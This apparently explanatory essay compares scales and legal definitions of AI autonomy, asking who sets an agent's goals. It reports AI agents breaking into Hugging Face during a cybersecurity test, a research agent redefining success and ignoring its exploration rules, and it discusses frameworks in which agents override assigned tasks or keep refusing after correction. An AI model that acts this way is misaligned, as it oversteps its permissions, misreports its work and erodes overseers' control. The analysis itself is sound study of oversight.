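| **5** | Full: it does all tasks without oversight or control | Unbounded: it does all of the above, generates its own goal structures and interprets underspecified objectives |

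The autonomy grades don't cover who sets the goal, so the autonomy entry in a profile doesn't show an agent's autonomy over ends. The ability to generate goals first appears at GC.5, a grade that also covers the ability to interpret a vague request. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note in their discussion of generality that more general agents can set themselves objectives in many domains, but they don't include this in the generality grades.

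### Four profiles from 2025

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published profiles of four systems. These are ratings from 2025 of systems that were mostly already old, so they illustrate the method and don't describe what current agents can do:

| System | Goal complexity | Autonomy | Generality | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AlphaGo** | GC.2 | A.3 | G.1 | E.1 |
| **ChatGPT-3.5** | GC.3 | A.2 | G.3 | E.2 |
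| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools** | GC.4 | A.3 | G.3 | E.3 |
| **Waymo's self-driving car** | GC.4 | A.4 | G.2 | E.4 |

Efficacy combines the size of an agent's effects with the kind of environment it works in. AlphaGo can only change a simulated Go board. ChatGPT-3.5 can only affect the world through people who read its answers. A Waymo car drives in real traffic and may cause irreversible harm.

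AlphaGo gets a low grade for goal complexity because its only goal is to win, although winning takes a long sequence of moves. ChatGPT-3.5 gets GC.3 for handling complicated requests, but it lacks the reasoning to break down the hardest ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can coordinate several objectives, and the Waymo car balances safety, speed and comfort on the way to a destination.

People set the goal in all four cases, and none of the systems reaches GC.5. If AlphaGo had itself chosen to play Go, it would still be at GC.2, because it would have one goal and a long sequence of moves.

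### A light switch and an interest rate

To explain complexity, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare turning off a light with choosing the right interest rate for a national economy. Suppose a home assistant has no task and nobody has asked it to save electricity, but it decides it wants the hall light off and turns it off. Suppose also that a central bank tells a second agent to keep inflation at 2% and lets it set interest rates however it likes.

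The home assistant chose its own end, but its goal is single and direct, which puts it at GC.1. Generating a goal isn't enough for GC.5, because an agent at that grade must also be able to do everything in the grades below. The bank's agent had no say in its end, but it belongs at GC.4, three grades above the home assistant, because it has to forecast prices, weigh inflation against jobs and time its decisions.

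Suppose the bank replaces its target with an instruction to "keep the economy healthy". The second agent then has to decide what a healthy economy is, and GC.5 includes this sort of interpretation. Whether the agent reaches GC.5 depends on what "goal structures" means. The agent constantly generates them if they are arrangements of subgoals under an assigned end, but not if they include the end itself. A footnote that describes goal systems at this grade as "self-modifying and self-generating" favours the second reading, but the wording of the grade is ambiguous. An evaluator who reports GC.5 may therefore mean that an agent picks its own ends or that it interprets vague instructions well.

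Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the dimension complexity, and they use it mainly to work out how hard it will be to check that an agent is doing what people want. At GC.1 they suggest comparing the agent's output with its instructions, much as one might compare an automatic summary with human-written ones. For more complex goals, overseers may need other AI systems to help evaluate the work, or tools for inspecting the agent's internal reasoning. This advice is sensible for an agent with an assigned goal, but the home assistant had no instruction about the light, so an overseer using the check for its grade would have nothing to compare its action with.

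The profile describes Agent B better than a single list of levels can. B chooses a project but needs approval for every action, so A.1 is probably the nearest autonomy grade. Its goal complexity depends on the project. It might show GC.4 if it chose to organise a charity auction, but GC.1 would cover sending the whole budget to a food bank. The two scales separate B's supervision from its goals, but the goal complexity scale measures how difficult those goals are without recording who chose them.

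The framework in *Bridging Cognitive Architecture and Developmental Measurement for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) puts goals, tasks and action sequences under one heading, autonomy, which it defines as generating them without explicit instruction. It assesses autonomy through self-awareness, explainability, and security and trust. An agent could recognise its limits, explain its decisions honestly and behave safely without ever generating a goal, so these assessments would be poor measures of autonomy over ends.

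### Goal formation in active and idle periods

Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, draws the line between ends and means more clearly. Presgraves, an independent researcher, published the scale in July 2026 to measure how far a system directs itself, as opposed to how capable it is. It has seven dimensions: cognitive autonomy, temporal persistence, environmental agency, social agency, creative agency, self-awareness and goal formation. The levels have the same names in every dimension, and these are their tests for goal formation:

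| Level | Name | Goal formation |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | Dormant | No capability |
| **1** | Responsive | Carries out only the immediate task in the prompt |
| **2** | Conditioned | Splits assigned goals into subtasks using predefined templates |
| **3** | Contextual | Adapts its subgoals to achieve an assigned objective |
| **4** | Self-directed | Generates and pursues long-term objectives of its own, independently of prompts |
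| **5** | Sovereign | Defines its own core purpose and overrides assigned tasks that conflict with it |

Someone else supplies the agent's objective up to Level 3, and the agent supplies its own from Level 4. Agent A is at Level 3 when it writes a report on a subject its user chose. If it chose the subject itself, it could move to Level 4 with the same tools and supervision. Agent B could also qualify for Level 4, because that level allows a person to keep approving its actions. B can therefore rank above A on this dimension, which reverses their order on most scales of supervision.

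The tests still partly measure complexity. The home assistant that turned off the light had a goal of its own but not a "long-term" one, so it doesn't meet the test for Level 4, and the lower levels don't cover self-set goals. Presgraves's general description of Level 4, which applies to all seven dimensions, also includes setting subgoals autonomously. One of its examples, a system that notices a problem its user has missed and starts work on it, may well be serving the user's end.

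Presgraves gives each dimension two scores. The *Active* score covers periods when a user has started a task or conversation, and the *Ambient* score covers idle periods. A coding agent might make hundreds of decisions during a task and then do nothing until the next one, and a single score would hide this. The goal formation scores for the six systems he rated were:

| System | Active | Ambient |
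|---|---|---|
| **Airi**, a companion | 3 | 4 |
| **Hermes Agent**, a task agent from Nous Research | 3 | 2 |
| **Manus 1.6 Max**, a task agent | 3 | 0 |
| **Claude Code**, with Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0 |
| **Siri** | 2 | 0 |
| **ChatGPT**, with GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 0 |

During a task, Airi scores no higher on goal formation than the three task agents, but it scores higher when nobody is using it. Airi gets 4 for idle periods, the only score in the table that implies an agent has objectives of its own. Hermes gets 2. It runs a nightly cycle of self-improvement, and Presgraves attributes all its idle work to schedules.

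Presgraves, who built Airi, did all the rating himself. He discloses the conflict of interest and describes the scores as provisional because no second rater has checked them. He rated Airi after about eleven months of interaction with it, but rated the other five systems mainly from public documents and known product behaviour as of May 2026. He also developed the scale alongside the systems it was first meant to score, and warns that high scores may partly reflect this.

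On July 16, 2026, Presgraves raised Airi's idle score for goal formation from 3 to 4 because of features released in June. He had rescored all six systems nine days earlier. Each composite score is the average of seven dimensions, so the change raised Airi's Ambient composite from 3.71 (26/7) to 3.86 (27/7). Its Active composite is 3.71. Presgraves presents Airi as the only system that scores higher when idle than when active, but without this revision its two composites would be equal.

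### What removing the triggers can detect

To get Level 4 for idle periods, a system has to pass Presgraves's *Idle-Gap Test*. The evaluator creates an idle gap by removing all user prompts, scheduled triggers and environmental events, then watches the system. The system passes if it does something that comes from its internal state. If it produces nothing, its Ambient score can't exceed 3.

Clocks complicate this because even a self-directed program needs something to make it run. Presgraves treats a clock as a *rule* if someone who knows the rule could predict the output, as with "post a quote every hour", and as a *substrate* if it only provides computing time and the system's internal state determines what happens next. The evaluator leaves a substrate running because it isn't a trigger. Airi combines a timer with interruptions that depend on its state, and its idle scores of 4 rely on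 this distinction. Presgraves accepts that a rater who rejected the distinction would cap those scores at Level 2, which would lower Airi's goal formation score to Hermes's.

Even with the distinction, the test detects who started an activity much better than who set its goal, because an agent's internal state can contain a goal that someone assigned. Suppose a woman tells her companion agent to make her a better cook by any means it chooses. Three days later, with no message, schedule or event to prompt it, the agent reads its own notes and begins to write her a course on sauces. Nobody could have predicted the course from the agent's clock, so the activity passes the test, even though the woman set the end. A robot that stops fitting tyres to recharge because of a built-in drive would pass in the same way.

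Presgraves could reply that passing the test is necessary for Level 4 but not sufficient. The agent must also have objectives of its own, and the cookery course isn't the agent's own. That is correct, but the rater must then trace the objective back to its source, and the scale includes no method for doing so. Presgraves designed the scale to work from observable behaviour, without access to a system's internals. A rater who arrived on Thursday would see the same behaviour whether the agent had remembered the woman's request or had invented the project.

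The test can also miss an agent that chooses its ends. A version of Agent B might stay switched off until its owner sends it a monthly budget, then pick a cause that the owner has never heard of. If the evaluator removes the owner's message, the agent does nothing and fails the test. It might still get Level 4 for active periods, but Presgraves acknowledges that this score has no equivalent test and rests partly on judgment.

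An evaluator may need to read an agent's files to find out who gave it a task. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran a group of agents for two weeks on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants. By default, a "heartbeat" prompts each agent every 30 minutes to follow a checklist in one of its files. The owner can use such files to instruct the agent, but the agent can also edit them. If an agent answers an email after a heartbeat, the file's edit history might show who put that item on the list, but the heartbeat's timing and the email would not.

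Shapira and colleagues point out that an agent could use the checklist to keep working towards a goal without further prompting. Their agents rarely or never did so. They usually asked people for detailed instructions, and one agent, Ash, did this even after being told to act autonomously. Scheduling bugs may partly explain this, but Shapira and colleagues did not see the agents behave differently after fixing the setup. People started most of the agents' actions and provided most of the high-level direction.

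A philosopher might doubt that any amount of idle activity shows that a system has its own goals. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, argues that AI agents currently act for purposes imposed by others, while living things have purposes of their own. Shea thinks this could change, and sees "tiny hints" of AI systems moving toward having their own purposes. If Shea is right, Airi could pass the trigger test every day without having a purpose of its own in this deeper sense, though an overseer would still want to know that nobody had asked for what Airi was doing.

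### Agents that decline instructions

Presgraves's highest level of goal formation includes overriding an assigned task. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that agents with far less autonomy should sometimes override people too. A trained guide dog, for example, refuses a blind handler's command to walk forward if a car is coming.

Mirsky adapts the levels of driving automation to agents in general and then describes what disobedience would look like at each level:

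| Level | What the agent does | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| **L0: No autonomy** | Follows a hard-coded routine | None, though a robot arm with a faulty motor may seem to disobey |
| **L1: Support** | Supports what a person does | A grammar checker corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction |
| **L2: Occasional autonomy** | Does well-defined subtasks alone | A robotic vacuum refuses to go on cleaning because a small animal is in its path |
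| **L3: Limited autonomy** | Acts alone in some conditions and decides when to hand back control | A surgical robot pauses a person's suturing when it detects unexpected bleeding |
| **L4: Full autonomy under constraints** | Acts alone continuously, but people can override it | A warehouse robot crosses a restricted zone in an emergency |
| **L5: Full autonomy** | Acts alone in all conditions | A digital agronomist gives a farm over to a crop outside its original mission |

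Shapira and colleagues placed their OpenClaw agents at L2. The agents could send emails and run commands by themselves, but they couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it back, as an L3 agent would.

Mirsky introduces full autonomy as a state in which an agent may generate and revise goals. But Mirsky assumes that every agent above L0 keeps to a *persistent mission*, the goal or set of objectives it is meant to achieve. Any goals that an obedient L5 agent generates are therefore subgoals of its mission. The mission can change only when an L5 agent disobeys, by which Mirsky means that it rejects the mission as a whole.

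The agronomist may change its mission without replacing the farmer's end. If its mission was to grow wheat because the farmer wanted an income, and it switches to lentils because wheat prices have collapsed, it still serves that end. But if it switches because it finds lentils more interesting, it has replaced the end.

### Refusing for the principal's sake

Below L5, most refusals follow the same pattern. Mirsky describes a five-step model, developed with Peter Stone, that an agent can use to decide whether to disobey. Suppose a guide robot's handler tells it to turn left:

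1. The robot has a standing objective, which is to keep the handler safe.
2. It interprets the immediate instruction to turn left.
3. It infers the plan behind the instruction, such as reaching the pharmacy by the main road.
4. It checks the plan against both objectives. The turn is safe, but the main road leads to a crossing that the handler can't use safely.
5. It mediates, by proposing another route, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the instruction.

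The model has no step for revising the standing objective. The robot rejects the subgoal of turning left but still takes the handler to the pharmacy. This is autonomy over means, although a handler who prefers the main road may see it as more than that.

Mirsky considers the objection that a machine can't really disobey if its developers programmed it to refuse, and replies that it still genuinely disobeys its user. The objection and the reply can both be right, because the machine refuses its user while obeying its developers, as Molina's law-abiding car does.

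An agent that refuses a request for the sake of its principal's deeper aim is harder to classify when the principal has never mentioned that aim. An example is Falcone and Castelfranchi's travel agent, which books no train because the client's meeting clashes with a hospital appointment. One way to classify its autonomy is to have the client say that he knows about the appointment and wants the train anyway. If the agent then books the train, it was choosing means to an end it had partly guessed, and it let the client correct the guess. If it still refuses because its developer forbade it to help people miss medical treatment, it is obeying a different principal. If no principal's goal or rule explains the continued refusal, the agent has dropped the end it was given, which is autonomy over ends.

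The agent's freedom also depends on how deep an aim it appeals to. The client wants the train in order to attend a meeting, the meeting in order to keep his job, and the job as part of a good life. An agent that refuses because the train won't arrive in time for the meeting has little freedom, but one that refuses because it doesn't think the job contributes to a good life can justify almost anything, because it has to specify so much of what a good life is. It would nominally be acting for the client's sake while deciding what the client should want.

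Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and proposes testing for it by whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The guide robot would fail this test because it refuses in the handler's interest.

The article applies the definition to a group of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to do well on an assigned cybersecurity test. It concludes that they had no agency because they were serving that assigned goal. But a minority of the agents refused to take part, calling the plan "unethical" and outside the scope of their task. The first reason seems to meet the article's own definition of agency. The second suggests that the agents were being faithful to their assignment, and they turned down a plan from other agents, not the task people had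 set. Their refusal is therefore weak evidence of autonomy over ends, even if "unethical" expressed a value of their own.

Mirsky recommends that researchers begin with cases in which the agent and its human teammates have fully aligned objectives, and that designers keep ultimate control. When objectives are fully aligned, an agent's refusals will all be in its principal's interest. Otherwise, an agent with a different end could present its own preference as concern for the principal, who could not tell the difference from the first refusal.

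## Scales for AI systems that do AI research

Most of the frameworks so far assume that people supply the goal before the work starts. That assumption is harder to make in science, where choosing a question is part of the work and sometimes the hardest part. Unlike a driving scale, a scale for AI systems that do research therefore has a reason to cover the choice of goal.

AI companies have begun to publish such measurements because they use their models to develop new models. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the extreme case, *recursive self-improvement*, as a model building its successor fully autonomously. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported how much of their research AI does.

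### From a company's aim to its code

Suppose an AI company runs a project on invented references, a fault in which a language model cites books and articles that don't exist. Five choices lead from the company's general purpose to a running program:

1. The *aim* is to build assistants that people can rely on.
2. The *agenda* is to stop models from inventing references.
3. The *question* is whether rewarding a model for admitting ignorance reduces invented references without making it refuse questions it could answer.
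4. The *experiment* is to train two copies of a small model, reward only one of them for admitting ignorance, and compare them on 1,000 questions.
5. The *code* trains the copies and checks each reference against a library catalogue.

Each choice serves the one above it. The research question is a subgoal for the company, but it is the end for an agent assigned to answer it. An agent that picks its own question within an assigned agenda is still choosing a means to the company's aim, though an unusually high-level one. It has autonomy over ends at the company's level only if it can abandon that aim or choose another. A vague aim such as "make AI better" makes the distinction less clear, because the agent would have to specify most of the goal itself.

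A company would probably hand these choices over from the bottom up, starting with the code, but it could instead let a model select the questions while people design the experiments and write all the code.

### Six automation levels

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. To measure the first, Anthropic built a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The index uses the scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI. O\*NET is a database of the tasks that make up American jobs. Epoch AI similarly broke AI research into more than sixty tasks, and it rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

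Anthropic calls the ratings automation levels, or AL. Epoch AI's definitions, applied here to the project on references as a whole, are as follows:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do | In the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AL0: Not used** | Nothing | Everything | A researcher works without AI |
| **AL1: Marginal** | Occasionally helps with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | Work much as before | It suggests a clearer title for the results |
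| **AL2: Assists** | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the steering and review everything | It helps to debug the training program |
| **AL3: Collaborates** | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together | It writes the code for an experiment that a researcher designed |
| **AL4: Leads** | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct its course and approve the output | It gets the question from a researcher, then designs and runs the experiment |
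| **AL5: Autonomous** | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing | It does all the work by itself |

When Anthropic reports that its model Claude "leads" some work, it means that Claude did most of a requested task under human supervision. In ordinary English, someone who leads a project often decides what the project is, so readers could think that Claude chose the task. The headline of Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, makes that misreading easier.

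Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3, where people still directed Claude closely. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic produced these figures itself, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company used internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI did. Epoch AI also calls its own ratings quite subjective. The 26% depends heavily on where a rater draws the line between "close" direction and supervision, and two honest raters could easily disagree.

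### Whether a level depends on who picks the problem

None of Epoch AI's six definitions depends on who picks the research problem. Agent A, which works unsupervised to write a report on a subject its user chose, would be at level 5 because it does the whole task with almost no human involvement. It would still be at level 5 if it chose the subject itself.

Anthropic's version of the top level may be stricter. In Mint's account, an AL5 system could identify a problem, work out what solving it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without people. Agent A didn't identify its own problem, so by this description it would be at AL4 at most, even though nobody supervises it. Choosing its own subject could then move it to AL5. But identifying a problem might also mean noticing that last night's training run had crashed. On that reading, even AL5 doesn't require a system to choose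 its own ends, because fixing the crash is a subgoal of whatever the run was for.

Epoch AI's list of tasks separates the two kinds of autonomy better than its levels do. It groups the tasks into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating, so an evaluator can rate AI's part in choosing a project separately from its part in carrying it out. Agent B, which chooses its own project but needs approval for every action, might get a 4 for deciding what to work on and at most a 3 for building, while Agent A would get a 0 for deciding and a 5 for building. Epoch AI also took extra care to separate tasks that call for "taste", such as judging whether a new training method is worth scaling up, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

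A single percentage hides this distinction. Suppose deciding what to work on makes up 5% of a company's research effort and coding makes up 40%. The company would report 40% if AI led all the coding and nothing else, but only 5% if AI instead led all the decisions about what to work on, even though that would give AI far more control of the company's agenda. Anthropic's 26% could in principle describe either sort of work, and separate figures for the six phases would show which.

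### OpenAI's intern and its planned researcher

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses two job titles instead of six levels. An automated *research intern* does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled person several days. OpenAI announced on September 6 that, by its own measurements, it had built one.

In the project on references, the intern could write and run the code. It might also design the experiment if the task were to answer the question, but the word "well-defined" implies that somebody has already decided what would count as an answer. OpenAI states that "people still set our research priorities". Its staff also choose which findings to follow up and decide on scaling, pausing and releasing systems. This describes how the company works and doesn't rule out that its models could make some of those choices.

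The next title is *automated AI researcher*, which OpenAI plans to reach by March 2028. The researcher would work "under human supervision" to further progress on deep learning and alignment, enabling iterative improvements. This definition replaces the human direction in the intern's definition with supervision, and the well-defined tasks with progress in two whole fields. A system with such a broad assignment would almost certainly have to pick questions, and perhaps agendas too, but OpenAI doesn't specify which of these choices people would keep. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, speaking of "a whole research lab in a data center". Most labs choose many of their own questions even when someone else sets their aim and pays for the work.

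The boundaries fall roughly here:

| Choice | AL3 | AL4 | AL5 | OpenAI's intern | OpenAI's planned researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | People | People | Not specified | People | People, in broad terms |
| **Agenda** | People | People | Not specified | People | Not specified |
| **Question** | People | People | AI, in Mint's account | People | Probably AI |
| **Experiment** | People | AI, supervised | AI | Depends on the task | AI, supervised |
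| **Code** | AI, closely directed | AI, supervised | AI | AI, directed | AI, supervised |

OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents into Epoch AI's phases, which gives some evidence about the top rows. Every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. This probably understates planning, because an agent could set a year's priorities in very few tokens. The agenda "stop models from inventing references" takes five words, while the code for one experiment may take thousands of lines.

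Evidence on the lower rows is easier to interpret. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. So the intern still needed a good deal of help with means, at least on longer tasks.

### What people kept in an outside test

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions from outside the two companies. The team, which included researchers from Princeton and the UK AI Security Institute, took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to give models that make predictions from tables a detector that flags new data that differ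 from the data the model learned from.

For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a compute budget to write a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors then graded the result.

People kept control of the question, the budget and the final judgment. They wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, so the agents chose the hypotheses, data, experiments and code. People also intervened to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. This is close to Epoch AI's AL4, though people corrected the agents much less along the way than that definition allows.

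The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. The authors found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped good hypotheses after small, weak tests and had mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats. The AI reviewer they consulted never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, but neither agent started over.

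The agent working on the detector also changed what it was trying to show. After its early designs failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the inference "a huge leap". A negative result can answer whether a detector is possible, but it doesn't satisfy a request to design one, so the agent had changed what counted as success. A human researcher could have dropped the question, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the agent had to produce a paper and had no option to abstain, which may have led it to make this change.

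People also lost some of the choices they meant to keep. They set rules for how long the agents should explore before committing to an approach. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents acknowledged the rules at first but later ignored them, which Kirgis and colleagues attribute to poor management of what the agents kept in memory. A table of who decides what can therefore match the intended arrangement but not what happened during the run.

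Anthropic got a better result with agents whose goal was more fully specified. According to GRC Report's *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development*, the agents designed their own experiments and closed nearly all of a performance gap in an AI safety problem. People had defined the problem and the scoring criteria, so these agents always had a score to improve, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to judge for themselves what would make a convincing answer. The difference suggests that agents find specifying a research goal harder than pursuing one, although the problems and set-ups also differed in other ways.

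Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They repeated the detector test with GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar failures, although this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days and made more use of realistic data. Anthropic has released newer models since, so the scores may already be out of date. The experiment also did not test whether agents can choose good research questions, because people supplied both questions.

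### Measuring speed instead

Another scale, in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, ranks these systems by how many times faster they make the labour of AI research. On such a scale, a system that doubles the pace by writing code for other people's questions ranks the same as one that doubles it by choosing better questions.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the speed of progress at Anthropic with unusual access to the company. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the increase. This gives some outside support to the view that AI is doing a lot of the research, but it doesn't confirm the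 26% figure.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't fully check METR's reasoning. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster. It plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor its published measurements. Those evaluators could sample the work that Claude "led" and find out who chose each research question.

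## Legal definitions of AI and the removal of "human-defined objectives"

Lawmakers also use "levels of autonomy" in their definitions of AI. These definitions determine which systems a law covers, and they are much harder to change than researchers' and companies' autonomy scales. One widely copied definition originally specified that an AI system's objectives were "human-defined", but its drafters removed that phrase four years later.

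### The OECD's revision

The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first AI standard that governments agreed on. The recommendation isn't binding, but the G20 drew its own AI principles from it.

The OECD originally defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". It added in a separate sentence that AI systems operate with varying levels of autonomy. Under this definition, people set the objectives and systems differed in how independently they pursued them, much as in the ALFUS framework for unmanned vehicles.

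On 8 November 2023, the OECD's governing council adopted a new definition of an AI system as one that works "for explicit or implicit objectives" and infers from its input how to generate outputs. A separate sentence still covers autonomy, along with adaptiveness, the capacity to change after deployment.

In its official list of reasons, the OECD says this edit clarifies that objectives may be explicit or implicit, but it doesn't explain why it removed "human-defined". According to a post on the OECD's AI website, which gives only its writers' own views, an objective is explicit if, for example, a developer programs it directly. An objective can be implicit in rules that a person has specified, and it can also be implicit "when the system is capable of learning new objectives".

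The post gives two examples of implicit objectives. A self-driving car's program may contain traffic rules without stating their objective, which is to protect lives. ChatGPT acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback on its answers. People did much to shape the objectives in both cases, but nobody wrote them into the program. "Human-defined" was therefore slightly misleading, and the OECD had good reason to reconsider it.

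However, "human-defined" described who set an objective, while the new phrase, "explicit or implicit", describes whether anyone has stated it. If a shop wrote "reduce refunds" into its agent's instructions, and another agent wrote a goal it had set itself into its notes, both goals would be explicit in the ordinary sense of the word.

The *Explanatory memorandum on the updated OECD definition of an AI system* (2024) traces the objectives of every AI system, even implicit ones, back to a person who started its development. By removing "human-defined", then, the OECD did not mean that machines had begun to choose their own ends. The OECD also accepts that some systems develop sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems. In other cases, people don't fully know the objective in advance, as when a recommender system gradually learns what a viewer likes.

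Tracing objectives this far back has the same weakness as the argument that a designer sets all of an agent's ends. Somebody started the development of both Agent A, which writes a report on an assigned subject, and Agent B, which chooses its own project. The test therefore classifies both the same way, although only A's user decided what the agent would work on.

"Learning new objectives" is also ambiguous, because it could mean acquiring a goal through training or choosing one. A chatbot trained on people's ratings might learn to flatter them without anyone choosing flattery as a goal, whereas Agent B considers what to do with its budget and picks a goal. An overseer would want to know about both, but only B has exercised autonomy over ends.

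### The same change in the EU's AI Act

The European Union made a similar change over successive drafts of its AI Act. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The Council of the European Union, in which national governments negotiate, revised the proposal in its *Presidency compromise text* (2021) and again in its *General approach* (2022). The European Parliament adopted its own amendments in June 2023 and later published them beside the Commission's wording (European Parliament, 2024). The final law is the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024).

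| Text | Objectives | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **OECD, May 2019** | "Human-defined" | Varies between systems |
| **Commission, April 2021** | "Human-defined" | Varies between systems, according to a recital |
| **Council, November 2021** | "Human-defined"; the system works out how to achieve them | Varies between systems, according to a recital |
| **Council, November 2022** | "Final objectives given to them by humans", in a recital | The degree to which a system functions without human involvement |
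| **Parliament, June 2023** | "Explicit or implicit" | At least some independence of action from human controls |
| **OECD, November 2023** | "Explicit or implicit" | Varies between systems |
| **AI Act, 2024** | "Explicit or implicit" | Some independence of action from human involvement |

A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains a law without imposing duties. The 2022 recital separates ends from means more clearly than most autonomy scales do. In its description, people give the system its final objectives, the system infers how to achieve them, and autonomy is the degree to which the system functions without people.

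Parliament's recital kept part of this by contrasting "explicit human-defined objectives" with implicit ones. The corresponding sentence in Recital 12 of the final law no longer mentions humans and describes explicit objectives only as "defined".

Parliament adopted its wording five months before the OECD did, and each seems to have been following what the other was doing. Parliament wanted a definition "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations, and the post on the OECD's website gives alignment with the EU as one reason for the OECD's update.

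The old wording probably covered an agent that sets its own objectives, even though it might appear to exempt one. The Commission's proposal applied to software that *can* generate outputs for human-defined objectives, and an agent like B can presumably take orders as well. Only a system that was unable to pursue anyone else's goal would have been exempt. The new wording covers such a system too, but it removes the only reference to who sets the objectives.

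### Independence of action

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" but doesn't list any levels. Recital 12 explains the phrase as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and an ability to operate without human intervention.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret this very broadly. Systems range from those that people operate manually throughout, which the definition excludes, to those that can operate without any human involvement, which the Commission calls fully autonomous. A system needs only a little independence to qualify. It is enough if a person types in data and the system produces a recommendation that nobody specified exactly.

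Agents A and B both easily meet the definition. A person approves each of B's actions, but B works out for itself which actions to propose. A would meet the definition just as easily if A picked its own subject.

In EU law, autonomy most likely means independence of action, which is autonomy over means. Recital 12 refers to independence of *actions*. The examples in the Commission's guidelines concern producing outputs without manual control, and the guidelines discuss objectives as a separate part of the definition. Recital 12 could also be read to treat a human's choice of goal as "human involvement", in which case an agent that sets its own goal would have more autonomy. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

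### Objectives and intended purposes

The Commission describes explicit objectives as goals that a developer encodes directly, for example as a cost function (a formula that scores a system's errors). Implicit objectives are unstated, and an observer has to deduce them from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. They can come from training data or from the system's interaction with its environment, so a system can have a goal that no person intended.

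The subject that a user assigns to Agent A fits neither description well, because the developer didn't encode it and the user stated it. It may be closer to what the Act calls input. Agent B's project is implicit if an observer has to infer it from a series of payments, but if B announces the project, it is as hard to classify as A's subject.

The Act distinguishes a system's objectives from its *intended purpose*, which is the use intended by its provider, usually the company that developed it. Recital 12 explicitly allows the two to differ. In the Commission's example, a company's virtual assistant has the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures, while its intended purpose is to help a particular department with certain tasks.

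An intended purpose is the Act's nearest equivalent to an assigned end, but it describes the product a company sells. It may not show what an agent is working on at a given time or who assigned the work.

### What an overseer can see and change

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for recruitment and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must be proportionate to a system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which people use it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to implement.

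Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to rank applicants for nursing jobs, and a recruiter oversees it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable her to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
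- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt

The system's goal isn't on this list. Suppose the system has learned from old hiring decisions to prefer applicants who resemble the nurses already on staff. The recruiter can move good applicants up the ranking, but however many she moves, the system will still rank the next one by resemblance. She can also switch it off, but Article 14 doesn't expressly require a way for her to give it a better goal.

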